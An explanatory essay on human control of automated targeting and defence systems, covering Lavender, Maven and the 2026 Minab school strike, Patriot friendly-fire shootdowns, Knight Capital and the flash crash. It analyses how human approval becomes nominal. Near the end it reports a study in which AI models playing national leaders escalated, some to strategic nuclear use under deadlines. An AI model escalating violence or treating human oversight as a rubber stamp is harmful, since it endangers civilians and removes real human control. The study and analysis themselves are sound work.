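The cadets' results are encouraging, but they could check the advice more easily than the Lavender officers could. In the rounds that the researchers analysed for mistakes, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide. The researchers left out the harder rounds because a key feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. An officer with a name, a score and 20 seconds is in much the same position as a participant in those harder rounds.

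Lavender's reported accuracy may have made the problem worse. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account, in which officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once they saw that the system was usually right.

### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

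The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which, like Lavender, is a decision-support system. Made by the software company Palantir, it combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets and recommends weapons, and it contained Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

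O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month, or one every three or four minutes. These rates do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and planners had prepared some of the targets years earlier.

Accounts also differ on how many targets the software supplied. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

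The most scrutinized strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day. UN and Iranian officials initially counted at least 168 dead, many of them young children, and a UN mission later reported 157. The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but a wall had separated it from the compound for about a decade. The Decoder reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The database continued to list the school as a military facility.

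The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab strike by 23 October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the role of AI was still unresolved. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, as summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, attributes the strike to old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The New Indian Express article adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, maintains that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

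It is also unclear whether anyone carried out "target vetting", an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. In March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the site. If someone checked the site using only the official database, more time would probably not have helped, because the database was wrong. Looking at a current satellite image or the school's website might have been enough to catch the error.

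### What makes an approval effective

Approval is nominal when the rules require a person's consent but that person would almost always give it, whether the target was right or wrong, and effective when the person would usually refuse a wrong target. Several of the questions that the Geneva measures suggest for autonomous weapons also apply here, especially whether the person deciding knows what the system tends to get wrong.

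The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system making the recommendation. The Israeli army's earlier rule, which called for two pieces of human-derived intelligence, met this requirement. Reading the phone records that produced the score or checking a target against the database that supplied it does not. The reviewer must also look for the system's known mistakes. With Lavender, this would have meant finding out who was currently using the phone. A further check, shortly before the strike, would have been needed to establish who was in the house.

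How long this takes should determine how many targets an army approves in a day. If a proper check took half an hour, 100 reviewers could approve at most 1,600 names a day and would need 23 days for the whole list, as the table shows. An army the size of Israel's could probably have spared them for that long, though the delay would have let some militants escape or move. But B. described commanders shouting for more targets when the supply ran low. A reviewer under that pressure needs the authority to reject a name, or leave it undecided, without having to find a replacement.

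An army can test whether its reviewers catch errors. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, a careful reviewer should reject about 10% of the list, so a reviewer who approves nearly every name is missing most of the errors. Supervisors can also mix names they know to be wrong into a training list and count how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in a list like Lavender's, about 740 of the 3,700 wrong names would remain, compared with about 3,500 if they caught 5%.

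Israeli officers could reject the targets Lavender suggested, so there was a human in the loop, but according to B. they exercised very little control. If his account is wrong and analysts usually spent an hour checking each target against two independent sources, the same software could have been part of a sound procedure.

### Whether software could still do better than people

Supporters of these systems reply that unaided people also make terrible mistakes. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. B., who was critical of the process, said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane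 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Minab school strike may also support this argument. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports former officials' view that human analysts were responsible, and argues that software comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, could have found the school. An automated check against public maps would require few resources, and a warning that a "barracks" appears to have a playground could only make an attack on children less likely. This is a good reason to use software to remove doubtful targets from a list. Lavender mainly added targets, so its benefits depend on how accurate it was and how many people it added.

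Little evidence on accuracy has been published. Lavender is reported to be 90% accurate, but there is no comparable figure for human analysts assessing the same people. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reported that Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that personnel of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did better, correctly identifying a tank about 84% of the time. According to the Washington Post's sources, an internal Israeli audit also found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

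A fair test would give analysts old cases in which investigators have since established who was a militant. All the analysts would have the same files and time limit, but only some would use the software. The army would then count how many civilians each group marked as militants and how many militants it missed. After real strikes, investigators from outside the targeting unit would have to establish who had died. Israel and the United States could run both kinds of study with records they already hold, and publish the error rates without revealing how the software works.

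The results would have to include totals as well as rates. Suppose unaided analysts produce 1,000 names and get 20% wrong, while software produces 37,000 and gets 10% wrong. The software's error rate is half as high, but it puts 3,700 wrong people on the list instead of 200. Hitting more genuine targets might still save lives overall by shortening the war, but the software's defenders would have to show that. The Iran war is not an encouraging example. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after those first 1,000 strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

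## Patriot missiles in 2003: when the operator has seconds to stop a mistake

Commanders could have given officers more time to review each name Lavender produced, but a crew defending itself against an incoming missile has to decide before it lands. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In another incident, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

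A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where soldiers watch the radar screens. Its software classifies objects by how they fly and by whether they answer a radio query called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, a human in the loop must approve firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a human on the loop vetoes it.

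Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent about relying on it.

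### The three incidents

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

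The battery's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The battery crew fired at the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. The British inquiry found that if the battery crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile, but according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), both aircraft were believed to have been shot down in automatic mode.

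On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery was preparing to fire, but the pilot fired first. His anti-radiation missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. The official accounts give little detail about what happened inside the battery, including how the software had classified the F-16 and how long the crew had to decide.

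StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody could have vetoed a launch. However, the AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter at the scene who said that people on the ground first mistook the American missile for mortar fire. The mortar story may have come from that confusion.

By 2 April, Hawley explains, commanders had added a precaution by keeping launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could check again before anything fired. That night, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi ballistic missile. The battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected what seemed to be a missile, and its crew concluded that it was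 heading for them. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises US Central Command's findings, these reports made everyone involved more confident.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, identifies the battery near the front as Echo Battery. His sources, some of them unnamed, say its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. With seconds left, an officer at the command centre ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. Two missiles launched and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone could check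 it.

Central Command says instead that the command centre ordered the launch and that the batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never settle the question.

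### How the failures combined

The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, because its programmers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted the definition. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply would still have saved the aircraft. But the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

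The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships generally could not combine their radar data. *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense*, a Defense Daily opinion piece on the 2026 war with Iran, still describes the harm done when batteries cannot share precise radar tracks in real time.

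In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre were in contact and reinforced each other's mistake, so better links would not have been enough. Two Patriot batteries use similar radars and software, so one can easily repeat the other's error. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than a report from a different kind of sensor, or from an air controller who knew where the Navy's jets were, would have been.

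Finally, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and did little to prepare crews for false alarms, which were common. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion, saw non-existent missiles appear on its screens before the invasion. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

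### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even software that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can produce mostly false alarms.

If the software recognises all nine missiles and misclassifies a fraction *f* of friendly flights as missiles, it produces 41,000 × *f* false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is then 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*).

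| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | False alarms per real missile | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 46 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 4.6 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 69% |

Software that correctly classifies 99.9% of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in more than four out of five alarms. False alarms would outnumber real ones unless the software misclassified fewer than about one flight in 4,600. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq fired another six missiles that Patriot units let pass because of where they would land. Including those six lowers the ratio in the middle row from 4.6 false alarms per real missile to 2.7.

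The table also assumes that only one battery sees each flight. The coalition had about 60, and if every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake. One error per 100,000 observations would then have produced about 25 false alarms. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, though many did not correspond to any aircraft.

Crews ignored or caught nearly all of these. They shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights, but those were two of only 11 targets that Patriot units engaged. With the same software, a much larger share of the alarms would have been real in the war for which the Army designed its procedures. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000, about 96% of the alarms would have been real.

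### A veto without time to use it

The speed-of-failure argument holds that an autonomous system's errors can multiply faster than people can notice and stop them. It begins with a single decision: a right to veto an attack is worth little if understanding the mistake takes longer than the time left to act. (Errors that repeat across many copies or transactions, as at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, make the problem worse.)

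Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to read the symbol, 10 to try the IFF query, 60 to get an answer from headquarters through another battery, and 10 to decide. That takes 90 seconds, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60. They could have refused to fire at any point in that minute, but only by risking their lives on a guess that the software was wrong.

A crew in this position may reasonably fire even when most alarms are false. According to the MIT slides, failing to stop a ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch might destroy one aircraft. If there is an 18% chance that the missile is real, and a real missile would kill 100 people, holding fire leads to 18 expected deaths. Firing leads to about 1.6 if the target might instead be an aircraft with two people on board. Telling crews to be more sceptical does not change this calculation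 unless they also have a quick way to identify the target.

Long periods of monitoring make it even harder for operators to use the few seconds they have. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley cites evidence that people who mostly monitor automation are slower to detect a problem and retake control. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre on the grounds that he could have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command announced that nobody would be disciplined.

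The case of the other F/A-18 suggests how much a little more time can help. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the rear also saw that jet reclassified on its screen as a ballistic missile. It had orders to launch, but its officers had longer to examine the flight data and held fire. Trust in the system also mattered. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once, and the battery could not reach the command centre. Its officers had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing. The supposed missiles were probably friendly aircraft.

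The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, especially after short training built around rote drills. The Army did later teach crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened the training, and that similar errors still occurred in tests. More control will help only if operators have useful information to check and have practised checking it. Showing the object's speed beside the missile symbol might have helped the crew that shot down the F/A-18 more than another button to stop the launch.

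### USS *Vincennes* and human error

One reply is that people make the same mistakes when the launch isn't automatic. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The navy had since given captains more freedom to fire.

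The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, explains that his crew told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a navy plane landing on a carrier, which may explain the mistake. The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility, but its pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

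The *Vincennes* and the experiments on automation bias both show that keeping a person in the loop is not enough. The *Vincennes* is weaker evidence that software would have done better. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that judgement to people, which casts doubt on Kahn and her colleagues' claim that Aegis had identified the plane correctly. Aegis displayed the airliner's altitude correctly, but the confusing track numbers probably contributed to the human error.

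Another American ship, the *Sides*, had the same radar data and almost the same amount of time to decide. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Two copies of the same program will usually agree, but two captains may not, and their disagreement can alert them to a mistake if they have time to talk.

The problem recurred in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and shot it down over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that another of the ship's missiles narrowly missed a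 second jet.

### Defences too fast for individual approval

Some defences must fire too quickly to wait for a human decision, which is a harder objection for supporters of human control to answer. *Meaning-less Human Control* gives a reaction time of about six seconds for several close-in weapons, including the Goalkeeper naval gun. An operator cannot investigate a target in six seconds. Hawley, despite his criticisms of Patriot, also thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot.

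Requiring approval when there is little time to get it can disable a defence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

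The United States is considering an even faster defence. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the planned Golden Dome missile shield has "an autonomous element". He described an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of the missile's launch, before it releases decoys. The system would have to detect the launch, choose an interceptor and reach the target in that time, so a person would have very little time to make a decision.

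### Limits set before activation

People can still control such weapons by deciding beforehand when they may operate and what they may hit. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that someone has to switch an air-defence system to automatic, and the system then works only within set parameters. These limits can prevent many false alarms without making the software more accurate. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If corridors kept 95% of friendly flights out of the area where a battery could fire automatically, software that misclassified one flight in 1,000 would produce about two false alarms instead of 41, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 18% to about 81%.

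The target profile matters too. A captain could restrict her ship's gun to objects flying just above the water and directly towards her. Some anti-ship missiles are not much faster than an airliner, so speed alone would be a poor filter, but the altitude limit would exclude an airliner at cruising height. She could turn automatic mode on when an attack seemed likely and off before a friendly helicopter approached. She would still be making the decision, and she would have time to check what else was in the sky first.

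Limits set in advance fail if the people setting them do not know enough. The Tornado followed the published route to its base, but the planners had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. The standby rule was meant to give commanders a second look, but an officer removed that safeguard with an order whose effect he did not understand. It would have been safer to use separate commands for preparing a launcher and for letting it fire automatically, and to have crews practise both.

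For space-based interceptors, advance limits could specify the launch sites the system may watch and the hours when it may fire. Hawley quotes a US law that barred the government from developing strategic missile defences that could fire during or just after a missile's boost phase, when its engines are burning, without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Someone could argue that arming the system counts as that decision. That argument would be much more convincing if a commander armed the system for an hour, after strong evidence of an imminent attack, than if she left it armed for a year. Over a year, the interceptors would also detect test flights and satellite launches, and shooting one down could start a war.

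## Knight Capital in 2012: how an automated error grows before it is stopped

On 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital made about four million unwanted share trades in 45 minutes while the firm's staff tried to work out what was wrong. The case is useful for thinking about autonomous weapons because an automated system kept repeating a mistake and investigators documented almost every step. Knight's staff had most of an hour to respond, whereas the Patriot crews had too little time to stop a single launch, but the damage grew throughout that period.

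Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses such cases in his work on autonomous weapons. According to a review by AI and Faith, his book retells the Knight story and treats high-speed trading as a possible parallel to these weapons, because both involve fast, adversarial interactions in complex settings that nobody controls.

### From one missed server to four million trades

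The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

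The router's software still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, so nobody realised that the same setting would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

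Staff had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Trading began at 9:30. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, because the part of Knight's system that recorded this did not pass the information to the router. The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders, but it made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each, at an overall rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

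Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to orders. Several sources fed this account, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If those positions had built up in that account at an even pace, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

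Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down, so its technicians looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg on them, and more customer orders now activated it.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies and funds. It lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented this. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data to quote live prices. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

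### How wrong actions add up

The number of wrong actions that an automated system takes before someone stops it depends on four things:

*wrong actions = number of units × actions per unit per minute × share that are wrong × minutes until the halt takes effect*

The last term includes the time people need to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do and stop the system. Knight's staff noticed the positions early but spent much of the 45 minutes trying to understand them.

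Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) uses similar factors to define a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do before an operator can correct it. These factors include the weapon's rate of attack, ammunition, geographic reach, warhead power and type of target. Scharre also wants militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because a flaw in one copy of the software is probably in all the others.

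Suppose a commander sends out 20 armed drones, each able to make two attacks a minute, and needs 10 minutes to halt them if something goes wrong. In that time they can make 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong target, about 20 will. But if a software update has swapped the labels for friendly and enemy vehicles on every drone, all 400 will hit the wrong target.

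An average error rate can hide this difference. Two fleets that each make 400 attacks per mission could both have an error rate of 5%. If the first fleet's errors are independent, it will nearly always make between 10 and 30 wrong attacks per mission, which its commander can plan for. The second might make no errors on 19 missions out of 20 and attack only wrong targets on the twentieth. A test programme would have to look for faults that affect every drone at once, as well as measure how often a single drone is wrong.

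Such faults also occur in military equipment. Scharre describes the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when the computers on all eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had missed the problem. He reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

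Scharre thinks people are much less likely than machines to all fail in the same way, though soldiers who rely on the same software can still share a mistake, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

### Approving each attack, and capping the total

With a human in the loop, an error can repeat only if someone keeps approving it. To run the 20 drones at full speed, the commander would need 20 operators, each with 30 seconds per target. A single operator handling all 20 drones would have 1.5 seconds per target.

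Suppose the faulty update has reached every drone and the operators catch 80% of wrong targets. In the first minute they would reject about 32 of the 40 targets proposed, which should be reason enough to ground the fleet, but the drones would already have made eight wrong attacks. If the operators approved almost everything and caught only 5%, they would reject about two targets a minute. Operators who catch 80% would reject nearly as many on an ordinary day, when 5% of the targets are wrong. Nobody could therefore detect the fault from the number of rejections, and 380 wrong attacks could go ahead in 10 minutes.

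A cap can limit the damage even if nobody notices the error. The table shows how many attacks the same fleet could make under different limits.

| Limit | Total attacks | Wrong if errors are independent (5%) | Wrong if every drone has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; halt after 10 minutes | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| None; halt after 2 minutes | 80 | 4 | 80 |
| Drones switch off after 3 minutes | 120 | 6 | 120 |
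| Two attacks per drone | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Smaller area, where only 5 drones find anything to attack | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Smaller area and two attacks per drone | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

Scharre illustrates the effect of time, area and ammunition by comparing three anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little time to find a wrong target. Israel's Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles.

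Caps have a military disadvantage because they also stop correct attacks. A fleet limited to two attacks per drone would have to stop after a minute even if it was working perfectly, and a commander facing a large assault might need it to continue. She could reduce this problem by making the cap renewable, so that someone checks the results of the first 40 attacks before authorising another 40. Knight's own cap, a $2 million limit, was useless because exceeding it had no consequences.

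### When two automated systems react to each other

The formula assumes that a system acts at a steady rate. But if an opponent's system responds to it, each can make the other act faster.

Something like this happened in US markets in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), share indices that had already lost more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% in minutes.

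*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began selling them to one another. This increased the trading volume, which raised the number of contracts the program aimed to sell. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

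Knight's router malfunctioned, but the crash did not require a fault in any of the trading programs. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. Testing each program separately might therefore not have revealed a problem.

In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the findings, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said that there was no one culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called his conduct "significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. In war, an enemy would have a much stronger motive than that trader to feed false signals to the other side's software.

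Suppose a drone attacks by mistake, and each side's system answers every attack with an average of 1.5 attacks 30 seconds later. After five minutes, there will have been about 170 attacks. After 10 minutes, there will have been nearly 10,000, if both sides' ammunition lasts. Doubling the time to halt from five minutes to 10 therefore multiplies the total by almost 60, whereas it only doubled the number of wrong attacks by the single fleet. If each attack provoked an average of only half an attack, the exchange would end after about two attacks on average.

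In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) studied how AI models respond when an opponent escalates. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and choosing an action that could differ from it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

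Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew. Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, in which it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

The tournament was small and had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, though the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models tested took part when the decision was a move in an academic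 game. A model that escalates in a game might therefore behave differently inside a military system. Payne's models were also playing national leaders, a very different task from controlling a weapon that reacts within seconds.

A person can sometimes end an exchange by not responding. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

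### Trading halts and rules for every broker

A stop button at Knight would have saved the firm a great deal of money, but only an exchange can stop all the firms that trade on it. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Traders could still place or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could be filled. An auction then set a new price, and the futures soon began to recover.

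The pause applied only to that market. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require uniform price limits across all US share markets and the markets for related futures. In testimony that May, it said the futures had stopped falling when the pause began, while share markets, which had no such function, kept falling steeply. The company had an interest in praising its own system, but the regulators also found that the recovery began immediately after the pause. They found that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the worst of the crash.

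Regulators have since introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly. In 2016 Scharre reported that a handful were triggered on an average day and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers limit a crash once it has begun, but they would probably not have halted much of Knight's erroneous trading, because in many of the 154 stocks its trades did not move the price very far.

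Another SEC rule, the market-access rule adopted in 2010, is meant to stop errors like Knight's before they reach the market. It applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange. Brokers must have controls designed to block duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits, and must review these controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

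The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule. A rule that applies to all firms can therefore fail if nobody checks how firms apply it. But it lets a regulator punish a firm that lacks controls, and because competitors must have them too, a careful broker is less likely to lose business to a reckless one.

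Knight had much more to lose from a trading error, which cost it $460 million, than from the $12 million penalty, and even that risk did not make it careful enough. An army whose weapons kill civilians by mistake suffers far less of the harm itself, so self-interest is probably an even weaker safeguard in war.

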